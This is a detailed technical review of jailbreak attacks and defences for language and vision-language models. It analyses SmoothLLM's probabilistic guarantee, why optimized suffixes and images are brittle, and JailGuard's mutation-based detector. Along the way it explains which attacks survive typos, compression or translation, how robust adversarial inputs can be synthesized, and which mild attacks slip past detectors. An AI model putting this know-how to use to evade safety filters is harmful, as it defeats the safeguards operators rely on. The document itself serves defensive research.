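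| GCG | 76.4% | 4.9% | 59.4% | 11.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% |
| TAP | 71.2% | 38.4% | 51.2% | 19.2% | 58.4% | 56.8% |
| Other jailbreak prompts | 10.1% | 2.2% | 42.8% | 21.0% | 39.3% | 37.5% |

On GPT-4o and Claude, GCG prompts lost a much larger share of their success than TAP prompts did, as expected if GCG depends on exact tokens and TAP on meaning. But GCG prompts lost none of their success on Qwen3-VL, which is hard to explain if the suffix was causing that success.

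More likely, many of these GCG prompts would have succeeded without the suffix. Their 76.4% success rate on GPT-4o is far above the 4% that JailbreakBench measured for GCG on GPT-4. The models may have been answering requests they would have answered anyway, or the judge may have counted too many responses as successes. The study doesn't report success rates for the plain requests, so the losses on GPT-4o and Claude could mean only that these models refuse more often when instructions appear in images.

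### Typos and translation in short captions

Text inside an image can also mislead a model without jailbreaking it. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-Based AI-Generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) studied vision-language models that judge whether a picture is real or AI-generated. Writing "Answer: REAL" across the top of AI-generated pictures changed 57.8% of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts. Two random words of the same total length changed only 3.9%, so the caption's wording matters.

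Lee and colleagues then tested altered pictures and captions on two specialized detectors, using 200 pictures that both had classified correctly. JPEG compression and shrinking made the attacks more successful. But the detectors also made more mistakes on compressed or shrunken pictures with no caption, so the edits may have removed visual clues that the detectors needed. The captions still worked after compression, but these results don't show that compression made the captions themselves more effective.

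Translating the captions into Korean, Chinese or Spanish made plain labels such as "FAKE" and instructions such as "Answer: FAKE" much less effective at making real pictures look fake. However, translated instructions and file paths containing a translated label still often made fake pictures pass as real. An attack that relied only on the captions' meaning should have worked about equally well in every language the model understands. The detectors may understand some of these languages poorly, or they may respond to particular English words.

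Typos steadily weakened the instruction but had little effect on the file path. Lee and colleagues suggest that a path is still recognizable from its structure when some letters are wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the 30% setting changed about 30% of the characters in the short instruction but only one character in each of about 30% of the words in the file path.

The caption's length probably matters too. "Answer: REAL" has only 12 characters, so changing three or four of them can easily garble the one word the attack depends on.

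## Why optimized inputs break, and whether they must

Experiments can measure how often an edited attack fails, but a guarantee about future attacks requires an assumption about how suffixes behave. Robey and colleagues assumed that suffixes are brittle and calculated from that how often a majority vote should stop an attack. Their calculation doesn't explain why suffixes break. The likely causes are what the search rewards, how models respond to small changes, and luck.

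### A guarantee built on k-instability

Take a harmful request G followed by a suffix S that makes the model comply. Robey and colleagues call the suffix k-unstable if it fails whenever at least k of its characters have changed and works whenever fewer have:

J(answer to G + S′) = 0 exactly when d(S, S′) ≥ k.

Here J is the judge's verdict, S′ is the edited suffix, and d counts the positions at which the two suffixes differ.

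Let α be the probability that a single edited copy of the prompt fails to jailbreak the model. SmoothLLM stops the attack if at least half of its N copies fail. If the copies are independent, this happens with probability

P(attack stopped) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

For character swaps, α is the chance that at least k of the edits land in the suffix. If the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the defence edits M characters, then

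α = Σ C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M), summed from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S.

This sum also gives the probability of getting at least k of the m_S marked cards when drawing M cards from a pack of m. The full version has a small correction for random replacements that happen to match the original character. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) where C(m_S, i) belongs, and *Breaking the Assumptions* repeats the error. Kumarappan and Mehrotra print the correct form.

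Taken literally, k-instability is almost certainly false. It requires every string that differs from S in at least k places to fail, including any other suffix of that length that a second GCG search might find for the same request. It also implies that the success rate drops suddenly to zero, but measured rates decline gradually.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra fix both problems with a weaker assumption. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if a randomly edited prompt still succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k suffix characters have changed. Random edits will practically never turn one working suffix into another, so a second suffix no longer matters. The formula for the vote stays the same, and the single-copy probability becomes

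α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k edits land in the suffix).

### A worked case

Kumarappan and Mehrotra imagine an organization that wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps 10% of the characters, or 24. The organization accepts an attack success rate of ε = 0.05. On the fitted curve for swaps, success falls below that rate after six changes, so k = 6.

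On average, ten of the 24 edits land in the suffix, and at least six land there with probability 0.978. The attack therefore fails on any one edited copy with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929. With two copies, the attack has to succeed on both, so the vote stops it with probability at least 1 − 0.071² = 0.995. With ten copies, it has to succeed on six or more, and the bound rises to 0.99998. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for the 95% target, but by their formula two are enough.

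The result depends heavily on ε, and 0.05 looks too low. The fitted curve starts at a 30.5% success rate with no edits, so most of the suffixes behind it never worked. After six swaps the rate is 4.4%. If the suffixes that succeed after editing are among those that succeeded before, about 14% of the working ones survive. A guarantee against working attacks should use that figure:

| Assumption | One copy | Two copies | Ten copies |
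|---|---|---|---|
| k = 6, ε = 0 (strict version) | 0.978 | 0.9995 | above 0.99999 |
| k = 6, ε = 0.05 | 0.929 | 0.995 | 0.99998 |
| k = 6, ε = 0.14 | 0.841 | 0.975 | 0.998 |

Even the last row meets the target. A more serious problem is that ε describes a single suffix, while the curve averages over many. An average survival rate of 5% could mean that every suffix survives 5% of edits, or that 5% of suffixes survive nearly all edits and the rest survive none. In the second case, the vote stops about 95% of attacks however many copies it uses. Editing each suffix many times and reporting each one's survival rate separately would show which case is closer to the truth.

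The guarantee also depends on k. In the same 240-character prompt, at least ten edits land in the suffix only 58% of the time, and at least 15 only 2.5% of the time. Robey and colleagues chart their guarantee for k = 2, 5 and 8. But in their test on Vicuna, GCG still succeeded 13.9% of the time against two copies with 10% swaps, which fits a k of about 10, or about 8 if their code counted ties as wins for the attacker. So the more optimistic charts, for k = 2 and 5, don't describe their Vicuna suffixes.

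Both versions also rely on evidence about edits to the suffix alone, although SmoothLLM edits the request as well. The strict definition keeps the request G fixed, and the proof assumes that typos in G make no difference. The weaker definition covers the whole edited prompt, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated ε by editing only suffixes. Wolf and colleagues found that typos in a plain harmful request can be enough to get an unsafe answer from OLMo-2. On a model like that, the true ε would be higher than the measured one.

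### When the whole prompt carries the attack

A role-play jailbreak has no suffix to damage. *Breaking the Assumptions* points out that the guarantee does not apply to such attacks, because they are spread over the whole prompt and k is larger than the number of edits.

Suppose a role-play prompt has 1,600 characters and keeps working until 400 of them have changed. Swapping 10% of the characters changes at most 160, so no copy reaches the threshold. The formula then gives a lower bound of zero on α, which is consistent with any success rate. The defence can work even so. SmoothLLM cut the success rate of PAIR prompts on GPT-3.5 from 76% to 12%, but the guarantee gave no reason to expect that drop.

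Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that their version can cover PAIR with a larger k or ε. This works if the whole prompt counts as the suffix, but then every edit hits the suffix. The probability of at least k hits is therefore 1 whenever the defence makes at least k edits, and the bound reduces to α ≥ 1 − ε, which only restates the measured survival rate. The calculation for GCG is more informative because it accounts for edits that miss the suffix.

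Voting can also help an attack that succeeds on more than half of its edited copies, because adding copies makes it more likely that most of them succeed. SmoothLLM's protection therefore comes from the attack's brittleness, and voting only amplifies the effect of that brittleness.

### What the search rewards

GCG scores each candidate suffix by the loss on that exact string, so the search does not favor suffixes that would still work after a few typos. The result resembles overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples closely and does badly on new ones. Here the search has only one example, the unedited input.

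A search that doesn't select for robustness to edits won't necessarily produce fragile suffixes. If most working suffixes survived typos, GCG would usually find one that did. The explanation also requires fragile suffixes to be much more common than sturdy ones, or easier for the search to reach.

The FORCE study gives some evidence that optimized images break because they depend on a precise pattern in the model's early layers, which a change to the pixels reaches first. Lin and colleagues took an image optimized against LLaVA-v1.5-7B and mixed its internal representation with that of an ordinary picture, one layer at a time. In layer 31, close to the output, the attack still worked when 40% of the features came from the ordinary picture. In layer 11, it worked only when less than 10% did.

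Their evidence for a narrow region of low loss in the image itself is less clear. The pixel change they treat as enough to break the attack raises the loss from near zero to above 0.28. This loss is the negative log-probability of the agreeable opening, so if they summed it over the tokens, as their formula does, the model still has a 76% chance of starting with that opening at a loss of 0.28. Reporting how often the model complied at each distance would be more convincing.

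If overfitting is the cause, longer searches should produce more fragile inputs. Results on images fit this prediction. Attacks on image classifiers that took many small steps were easier to destroy than one-step attacks, and the LLaVA image came to depend more on fine detail as its search went on. The prediction would be easy to test on text, because Robey and colleagues saved 100 suffixes per model at ten points during the GCG search. The test would compare what share of their success rate early and late suffixes lose to the same typos.

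The overfitting explanation also suggests that an input will tolerate whatever varied during its search. Qi and colleagues' panda image worked on requests unlike the sentences used to optimize it, and the pattern that Kim and colleagues optimized on many pictures partly survived compression. But variety doesn't always produce an input that generalizes. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues tried to find one set of changes to a voice recording that would work for many spoken requests. One of their searches raised the success rate on the 60 requests it used but not on others.

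Like GCG, PAIR searches against a particular model, but its prompts kept more than half of their success on Vicuna under typos that stopped nearly all GCG suffixes. Searching against one model therefore doesn't by itself make an input as fragile as a GCG suffix, and the input's form also matters. PAIR's prompts lost more of their success on GPT-3.5, so readable prompts may also be somewhat overfitted.

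### Why random noise does so little

Mild noise hardly affected the optimized images on Qwen-VL, even though light compression stopped them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give an argument that accounts for part of this difference. They treat a model as roughly linear near a given input, so that its score is a weighted sum of pixel values. Adding a change η to an image x gives

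score(x + η) = w·x + w·η,

where w holds the weight of each pixel value.

Suppose each of n pixel values can move by at most δ. An attacker moves each one in the direction of its weight, so all the small effects add up to δ × n × (average size of a weight). If a coin flip decides each direction instead, most of the effects cancel. The total averages zero, and its typical size is only δ × √n × (root-mean-square weight). The ratio of the aligned change to the random one is

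√n × (average size of a weight) / (root-mean-square weight).

A 448 by 448 pixel image in three colours has n = 602,112 values, so √n is about 776. If the weights follow a bell curve, the second factor is about 0.8, and the aligned change moves the score roughly 600 times as much as the random one.

Random noise almost never resembles an attack, so a network learns little about attacks from training on it. Goodfellow and colleagues report evidence for this from an experiment on handwritten digits. Attack images fooled an ordinary network 89.4% of the time. Training the network on images with random noise of the same size left the rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while training on attack images reduced it to 17.9%.

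Blurring works differently because it removes the attacker's pattern. A simple blur replaces each pixel value with the average of a 3-by-3 block in the same colour. If the attacker raises or lowers each pixel value independently of its neighbours, each pixel keeps a ninth of its own change, and the changes from its eight neighbours mostly cancel. The attack's effect on the score falls to about a ninth, while the picture looks only slightly softer. Cropping and enlarging the image moves the pattern away from the weights it was built to match, and JPEG compression discards fine detail. A pattern made of broad, smooth changes would survive all three better.

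This account fits the ordering of the edits on Qwen-VL, but it fails on several of the details in *Seeing No Evil*:

- **Stronger noise:** The standard image succeeded 67% of the time with noise of 0.02 and 5% with noise of 0.05. A linear model predicts a negligible effect at both levels. It also predicts that noise will push the score up as often as down, so a working attack should keep working at least half the time. One unlucky noise pattern used for every request could produce 5%, but the attention-guided image fell sharply at the same level.
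- **Brightness and contrast:** A 10% increase leaves the pattern in place and, if anything, enlarges it. The standard image's success still fell from 61% to 6%.

Curvature may explain the noise result. Suppose the search has reached the bottom of a narrow valley, where the loss rises in nearly every direction. Random pushes then no longer cancel, because a step either way makes the attack worse. For noise with standard deviation σ, the average rise in the loss is about

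½ σ² × (sum of the curvatures in all n directions).

The damage grows with the square of the noise, so noise of 0.05 does about six times the damage of 0.02. With hundreds of thousands of directions, even a slight curvature in each could add up. This would also fit the FORCE test on Idefics3, where noise had no effect on images optimized on another model, since there is no reason to expect those images to be at a minimum of Idefics3's loss. Measuring the curvature on Qwen-VL would test the idea.

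*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear account more directly. Many neural networks are made of linear pieces joined at boundaries. The paper found that an ordinary image and its attacked version lie on different pieces, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. Its conclusion that this falsifies the linear explanation seems too strong, because a path can cross many boundaries and still be nearly straight if the slope changes little at each one. But the finding does mean the factor of 600 is only a rough guide.

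### Winners chosen partly by luck

Some inputs look brittle because someone picked them after they happened to succeed. Hughes and colleagues try random surface changes to a harmful request, such as odd capitalization, until one version gets a harmful reply. The request stays readable, and the method uses no gradient and doesn't build on earlier attempts.

Suppose each version has its own probability p of succeeding. If somebody tries many versions once and keeps those that succeed, the kept versions will succeed on a rerun at an average rate of

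(average of p²) / (average of p).

When all versions have the same p, this is p. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) repeated the method on Llama-3-8B and got 26,946 successes from 795,000 versions, or 3.4%. At that rate, a hundred tries would produce at least one success 97% of the time, even if no version were better than any other. The successful version's success rate would then appear to fall from 100% to 3.4% on retesting, whether or not it had been edited.

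Inputs that succeeded in real experiments do better than that but still fail most of the time when rerun. Hughes and colleagues reran successful inputs unchanged 100 times at temperature 1 and got harmful replies in about 30% of runs for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. The rate for text ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Setting the temperature to 0 helped only modestly, though individual prompts then tended to succeed or fail consistently.

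The audio tests separate luck from the effect of an edit. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, successful recordings worked 14.6% of the time when rerun unchanged. Applying the same changes again produced recordings that sounded identical but had slightly different waveforms, and the rate fell to 9.7%. Adding a spoken "please" and "thanks" to the original request reduced it to 2.5%, and speeding up the speech by 10% reduced it about tenfold.

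Adding the polite words cuts the success rate from 14.6% to 2.5%, about a factor of six. The larger drop, from the original 100% to 14.6%, occurs because the original successes were partly luck. So inputs can be brittle even when they were found without gradient search and contain an understandable request.

GCG is less affected by this kind of luck because it compares candidates by a computed loss, not by one randomly sampled reply. Its suffixes can still be unusual among their neighbours. At each step, GCG tests hundreds of candidates that differ from one another by one or two tokens and keeps the one with the lowest loss, which means that many nearby strings have a higher loss.

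### Whether brittleness is inherent

If optimized inputs break because the search ignores edits, a search that includes edits should find sturdier ones. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed this for image classifiers. Instead of scoring an attack on one exact image, they averaged over a distribution T of random transformations t:

maximize E[log P(wrong label | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

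The first term rewards success after a typical transformation. The second penalizes visible differences between the attacked image x′ and the original x, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

One study tested 1,000 attacked pictures under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time and the correct label 0.9% of the time. Under the same changes, it classified the original pictures correctly 70.0% of the time, so the changes left most pictures recognizable.

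The approach also worked on solid objects. Athalye and colleagues printed a patterned toy turtle and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. A printed baseball fooled the classifier less reliably. The classifier labelled it espresso, the chosen target, in 59 photographs and a baseball in ten.

Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial image generally needs larger changes to survive a wider range of transformations. An attack limited to barely visible changes may therefore be unable to survive every edit a defender could choose. The result also concerns classifiers, and making a classifier pick a wrong label is simpler than making a language model write a long harmful answer.

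Some optimized images survive edits even without such averaging. *PrivMark* (2026) describes small pixel changes that protect privacy by making a model refuse questions about a picture. LLaVA-1.5 refused 2.8% of the time with the clean picture and 72.7% with the protected one. Shrinking the protected picture to 90% left the refusal rate at 71.2%, while JPEG compression reduced it to 44.8% at quality 90 and 23.7% at quality 50. The same slight resizing had nearly eliminated the jailbreaks on Qwen-VL. Resizing therefore doesn't always destroy an optimized pattern, though pushing a model towards refusal may be easier than pushing it towards compliance.

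Attacks can also survive changes to the input. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that attack images against two robot-control models still succeeded at least 90% of the time after very heavy JPEG compression, compared with 23% and 14% for clean images. However, these attacks were not limited to small pixel changes.

Brittleness is therefore not inherent in optimized images. For text, the main evidence suggests the opposite. The attack that Robey and colleagues built against SmoothLLM used a similar averaging approach and did no better than ordinary GCG. But Athalye and colleagues optimized against the same kinds of transformation that they later tested, whereas Robey and colleagues optimized against token changes and then tested against character changes. One failed attempt with that mismatch doesn't establish that robust suffixes can't exist.

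Text may still be harder, because a suffix would need a lot of redundancy to survive character changes. If a defence swaps 10% of the characters, a five-character token stays intact about 59% of the time. A suffix of 20 such tokens keeps about 12 of them, and a different 12 in each copy, so it would have to work with almost any such subset. *Mask-GCG* found very little redundancy in ordinary GCG suffixes, where on average less than one token in 20 was dispensable.

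Ordinary language is redundant enough that a reader can usually follow a sentence with a few damaged words, but optimized suffixes lack this redundancy. A suffix that tolerated typos might therefore have to rely on recognizable words and phrases, which would make it more like a semantic jailbreak. The distinction between the two families would then depend less on how an input was found than on what the model responds to in it.

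## Detectors that compare answers to mutated copies

JailGuard, by Zhang and colleagues, runs the model on several mutated copies of each input, as SmoothLLM does. It measures how much the answers differ in meaning, rather than counting how many copies produced a jailbreak, and flags the input if any two answers differ too much. This can catch a role-play prompt that still works after most edits but occasionally gets a different answer.

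Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing responses to mutated copies works because attacks of every kind are less robust than ordinary requests. An attacker needs an elaborate template or a long search to get past safety training, so a small change can make the attack fail. If they are right, semantic jailbreaks are brittle too, and differences between the responses should reveal them as well as optimized attacks.

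### From eight answers to one verdict

JailGuard handles each input as follows:

1. Make eight mutated copies and get the model's answer to each.
2. Turn each answer into a vector V with a small embedding model, so that similar answers get similar vectors.
3. Compute the cosine similarity S of every pair of answers, which gives a table with eight rows and eight columns.
4. Divide each row by its total. Row i then holds eight shares, Q_i, which add up to 1 and describe how answer i relates to all the answers.
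5. Compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D between every two rows. It is zero for identical rows and grows as they differ.
6. Flag the input if any D reaches a threshold θ, set at 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

In symbols,

S_ij = V_i·V_j / (‖V_i‖ ‖V_j‖)

Q_i(x) = S_ix / (S_i1 + … + S_i8)

D_ij = Σ Q_i(x) log(Q_i(x) / Q_j(x)), summed over x = 1 to 8.

Suppose seven copies of a role-play prompt get a harmful answer and the eighth gets a refusal. Let the similarity be 0.95 between any two harmful answers and 0.60 between a harmful answer and the refusal (these numbers are invented). A harmful answer's row contains a 1 for itself, six values of 0.95 and one of 0.60, for a total of 7.3. The refusal's row contains seven values of 0.60 and a 1, for a total of 5.2. Dividing by the totals gives these shares:

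| Row | Harmful answer 1 | Each of harmful answers 2–7 | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer 1 | 0.137 | 0.130 | 0.082 |
| Refusal | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.192 |

The divergence between the two rows is

0.137 ln(0.137/0.115) + 6 × 0.130 ln(0.130/0.115) + 0.082 ln(0.082/0.192) ≈ 0.05,

which is more than twice the threshold, so JailGuard flags the prompt. Between two of the harmful answers, the divergence is below 0.001.

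One refusal isn't always enough to flag a prompt. If its similarity to the harmful answers were 0.80 instead of 0.60, the divergence would be about 0.009 and the prompt would pass. The method therefore needs an embedding model that places refusals well away from other answers. Zhang and colleagues tried two alternative embedding models on 1,000 text inputs, and average accuracy changed by less than two percentage points.

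When an attack fails on every copy, the eight answers are similar refusals with almost no divergence. JailGuard therefore flags any input for which all eight answers contain a refusal phrase, whatever the value of D. This rule would catch a GCG suffix that failed after every edit, so its detection would not depend on disagreement between answers.

### One odd answer or a majority

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference between JailGuard and SmoothLLM with a role-play attack on GPT-3.5. After 10% of the characters were swapped, the attack failed on only one of eight copies. SmoothLLM's vote therefore missed the attack, but JailGuard flagged it because one answer differed from the rest.

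If each copy fails with probability 1/8, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of eight fails is

1 − (7/8)^8 = 66%.

The chance that four or more fail is about 1%. A role-play prompt can therefore beat a majority vote almost every time and still get inconsistent answers in most tests. Even if only one copy in 50 failed, a set of eight would include at least one failure 15% of the time. For the same reason, rare odd answers to ordinary requests cause false alarms.

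The paper's ablation tests, which swap out parts of the detector, let readers compare the two rules on the same kinds of edit. The "any pair" columns use JailGuard's divergence test, and the majority columns use SmoothLLM's vote, which treats refusal phrases as the sign that an attack failed.

| Mutation | Attacks flagged, majority | Attacks flagged, any pair | Ordinary requests flagged, majority | Ordinary requests flagged, any pair |
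|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% inserts | 43.5% | 83.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| 10% swaps | 45.0% | 84.5% | 6.1% | 35.8% |
| 10% patches | 41.0% | 86.6% | 6.4% | 27.2% |
| JailGuard's own mix | 41.8% | 86.1% | 4.8% | 13.8% |

(The rates for ordinary requests follow from the reported accuracy and recall, which imply that 40% of the inputs were attacks.)

The any-pair rule roughly doubled the share of attacks detected, but it increased false alarms three- to sixfold. With 10% swaps, it flagged more than a third of ordinary requests. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that mutations hardly affect answers to ordinary requests. The claim holds better for JailGuard's own mutations, which are mostly gentler.

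Some of the gain in detection comes from comparing the meanings of answers rather than from the any-pair rule. Five of the twelve kinds of text attack in the test are hijacking attacks, in which planted text makes a model do a different task from the one its operator set. For example, text added to a scam message can make a spam filter judge a different, harmless message instead. When a hijacking attack fails, the model does its original task, which doesn't call for a refusal, so a vote based on refusal phrases misses the failure, while a comparison of meanings can detect it. A fairer test of the two rules would vote on whether the answers match in meaning.

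The ablations also suggest that some attacks break much more easily than others. When Zhang and colleagues picked one mutated copy of each attack at random, the model refused 40.5% of them. If every attack had that same chance of a refusal on each copy, eight copies would include at least one refusal 98% of the time, but JailGuard flagged 86% of the attacks. If one refusal is usually enough to cross the threshold, some attacks must have been much harder to break than average.

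### Readable attacks on GPT-3.5

The full dataset has 11,000 inputs and 15 kinds of attack. The twelve text attacks target GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, and the three image attacks target MiniGPT-4. Zhang and colleagues published the final version of the paper in December 2025, but both models date from 2023. JailGuard classified 86.14% of the text inputs and 82.90% of the image inputs correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would score 60%, and the best competing methods scored 74.33% on text and 70.70% on images.

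The text set contains no GCG suffixes or other strings found by gradient search. Its jailbreaks include handwritten templates, prompts from TAP, and prompts from GPTFuzz, a program that rewrites handwritten templates automatically. The text results therefore provide almost no evidence about optimized jailbreaks, but they suggest that readable attacks leave a model's answers less consistent than ordinary requests do. JailGuard flagged 86% of the readable attacks, and would have flagged only about 14% if they were as stable as ordinary requests.

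How well it worked depended on the mutation:

| Mutation | Attacks flagged | Ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Insert punctuation | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| Insert masks at random | 70.2% | 11.3% |
| Delete characters at random | 75.4% | 12.9% |
| Replace characters at random | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Swap in synonyms | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| Translate and translate back | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| Insert masks in key sentences | 79.2% | 11.6% |
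| Replace characters in key sentences | 84.2% | 19.5% |
| Tuned mix of three | 86.1% | 13.8% |

JailGuard's mix of mutations combines inserted punctuation, the literal text "[Mask]" placed in key sentences, and back-translation. JailGuard finds the key sentences by word frequency and edits them five times as heavily as the rest.

Character edits did worst on long templates. Inserted punctuation had the lowest detection rate of any mutation on GPTFuzz prompts and handwritten templates. Zhang and colleagues explain that scattered edits don't change what a template means, which is consistent with other experiments where role-play prompts still worked despite typos. But JailGuard also makes very few edits. It changes each character with a probability of 0.5%, or about eight characters in a 1,600-character prompt, whereas SmoothLLM's 10% setting would change 160.

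Rewording had a much larger effect on the long prompts. Synonym swaps detected 96.8% of TAP prompts, and back-translation detected 90.3% of handwritten templates. Both also caused many false alarms because they changed the meaning of some ordinary requests. In the semantic smoothing experiments, however, Phi-4 and Granite complied with role-play prompts slightly more often after rewording. Both results can be right because JailGuard needs only one odd answer to flag a prompt.

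A few attacks were much more brittle than that. With 10% inserts, SmoothLLM's majority vote detected 90.3% of the GPTFuzz prompts, so at least half the copies of most of these prompts got a refusal. It detected 62.8% of the prompts in a group of role-play and distraction attacks. These rates are high for readable text and resemble the large drop in PAIR's success under SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5. Perhaps readable jailbreaks only barely worked on GPT-3.5, so modest changes were enough to restore the refusal.

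Luck could also explain some of the divergence, because Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded on the target model. If an unchanged prompt gets a refusal 10% of the time, eight identical copies will include at least one refusal 57% of the time. None of the ablation tests runs the unchanged prompt eight times, so it isn't clear how much of the divergence comes from the mutations. An operator who only wants to block attacks may not need this control, but it is the most important one missing for a claim about brittleness.

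A role-play jailbreak typically asks for a long piece of invented text, while many ordinary requests have one right answer. Long invented answers will differ more from copy to copy even if the jailbreak succeeds on every copy, so JailGuard could be detecting open-ended requests as well as fragile ones. Testing it on harmless role-play prompts of the same length would separate the two, and would show whether it flags people who use chatbots to write fiction.

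### Typographic and optimized images

The image test is more useful for comparing the two families because it includes both optimized images, like those of Qi and colleagues, and two kinds of typographic attack. One kind puts the text on a blank background, and the other adds it to a picture made by an image generator. Zhang and colleagues classify the typographic images as hijacking attacks, though these images work like the typographic jailbreaks described earlier.

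| Mutation | Text on blank image | Text with generated picture | Optimized image | Ordinary input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and resize | 54.0% | 69.0% | 83.5% | 18.7% |
| Blur | 61.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 18.3% |
| Reduce colour levels | 57.0% | 70.0% | 88.0% | 18.3% |
| Random rotation | 66.0% | 70.0% | 86.5% | 17.8% |
| Horizontal flip | 67.0% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 19.3% |
| Random mask | 69.0% | 79.0% | 81.5% | 20.5% |
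| Average of all ten single mutations | 62.3% | 74.0% | 85.7% | 19.3% |
| Tuned mix of three | 77.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 20.7% |

With each of the ten single mutations, JailGuard flagged optimized images more often than either kind of typographic image, as expected. The gap was widest when the mutation reduced colour levels, with JailGuard flagging 88% of optimized images and 57% of those with text on a blank background. But typographic attacks were also about three times as likely as ordinary inputs to get inconsistent answers. With the tuned mix of rotation, blur and fewer colour levels, JailGuard flagged images that combined text with a generated picture just as often as optimized images.

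Testing on MiniGPT-4 probably exaggerates how much the answers diverge for optimized images. The model complies with about half of violent requests even with an ordinary picture, so if mutation stops an optimized image from working, each answer is still about equally likely to comply or refuse. Eight such answers include both outcomes 99% of the time. A model with stronger safety training would give eight refusals, which JailGuard could detect only through its all-refusal rule.

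The flip results raise the same doubt about random variation as the text test. A horizontal flip has only one possible result, so eight copies can include at most two different pictures, the original and its mirror image. Yet flips detected 83.5% of optimized images, the same share as random crops. The attack may work on the original and fail on the mirror image, which would make the answers disagree. Or MiniGPT-4's answers may vary between runs even on the same picture. Running the unaltered image eight times would show which explanation is right.

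### Steady attacks and unsteady requests

Most of the attacks that JailGuard missed were mild. In one example from the paper, TAP wrote a prompt asking for help with a story in which a character carries valuables across a border without attracting attention. GPT-3.5 treated this as an ordinary question and answered every copy in much the same way. Mutating a prompt will not bring back a refusal if the model was never inclined to refuse.

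Such a prompt may not count as a jailbreak, since GPT-3.5 might have answered the request without the story. While building an early version of the dataset, Zhang and colleagues removed questions that always got an answer when asked plainly, such as one about using social media during an election. If some borderline questions remained in the final set, the misses partly reflect how they labelled the data. Even so, the example contradicts the claim that every attack is less robust than an ordinary request, because an attack that a model doesn't recognize as harmful can be as stable as any other question.

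Most false alarms came from open-ended requests. A model asked to suggest names for a friendly group on Telegram gives a different list every time, whether or not the prompt is mutated. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous also cause false alarms, because the model may refuse a few copies and answer the rest. JailGuard handles some of these correctly. For example, other detectors wrongly flagged a request for code that imitates a "fake chatbot", but the answers to its copies diverged by no more than 0.013.

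Factual questions can trigger the detector too if it makes enough copies. When Zhang and colleagues used more copies of a question asking whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, over 70% of the answers had nearly the same wording. A few made the same point in different words, and this difference in phrasing raised the divergence to 0.11, more than five times the threshold.

Using more copies catches more attacks. On a sample of 1,000 text inputs, the share of attacks detected rose from 66% with two copies to 100% with 32, and on 200 image inputs it rose from 60% to 100%. But more copies also gave ordinary requests more chances to produce an odd answer, so accuracy for most mutations peaked at between six and 14 copies and then fell. With 32 copies, apparently no attack was consistent enough to escape, but this reflects the strictness of the test as much as the brittleness of the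 attacks.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on which ordinary requests are used. An early version of the paper took its 80 ordinary image inputs from MiniGPT-4's own published data. With random rotation, JailGuard flagged none of them, but it flagged 17.8% of the larger set used in the final version, even though the threshold was ten times higher. A model may give unusually stable answers to inputs from its own data, and its answers to a company's real traffic could be more or less stable than its answers to the final set.

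Real traffic would also contain a far smaller share of attacks than the text test, where 40% of inputs were attacks and 81% of flagged inputs were attacks. If only one prompt in a hundred were an attack, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that about 6% of flagged prompts were attacks. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a benchmark of defences, SmoothLLM caught 55.9% of attacks, but only 9.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These scores imply that attacks made up about 3.5% of that test and that SmoothLLM flagged roughly 19% of harmless prompts. It did especially badly on XSTest and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. So a majority vote can also cause many false alarms, although it did much better on the ordinary requests in JailGuard's dataset.

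### Tuning and independent tests

Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of mutations using 70% of the dataset, then reported results on all of it, so the headline accuracy is somewhat inflated. The inflation is probably small for inputs like those in the dataset, because they tuned only a few settings on thousands of examples. Accuracy stayed around 80% for most text mutations at any threshold between 0.01 and 0.1, and mutations picked at random gave 82.3%, compared with 86.1% for the tuned mix. A separate score on the remaining 30% would show how large the inflation is.

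They also estimate that the mix would reach 95.9% accuracy on text and 98.2% on images if it correctly classified every input that at least one of its three mutations gets right when used alone. Most of its errors were on such inputs. Reaching that accuracy isn't realistic, because it would require knowing in advance which mutation to trust for each input.

New attacks and new models are a bigger concern than the tuning. Zhang and colleagues warn that performance may drop on attacks they didn't test, and advise operators to retune the detector for their own system. Two independent tests in 2025 suggest the warning was justified. Both tests used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

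*JailDAM* (2025), which proposes a competing detector for vision-language models, reports that a 13-billion-parameter version of JailGuard mostly had an AUROC below 0.6, which is only a little better than guessing. JailGuard reached about 0.8 on one benchmark, JailBreakV-28K. The detection and false-alarm rates in JailGuard's own image test correspond to an AUROC of about 0.84, if straight lines join that one operating point to the ends of the curve.

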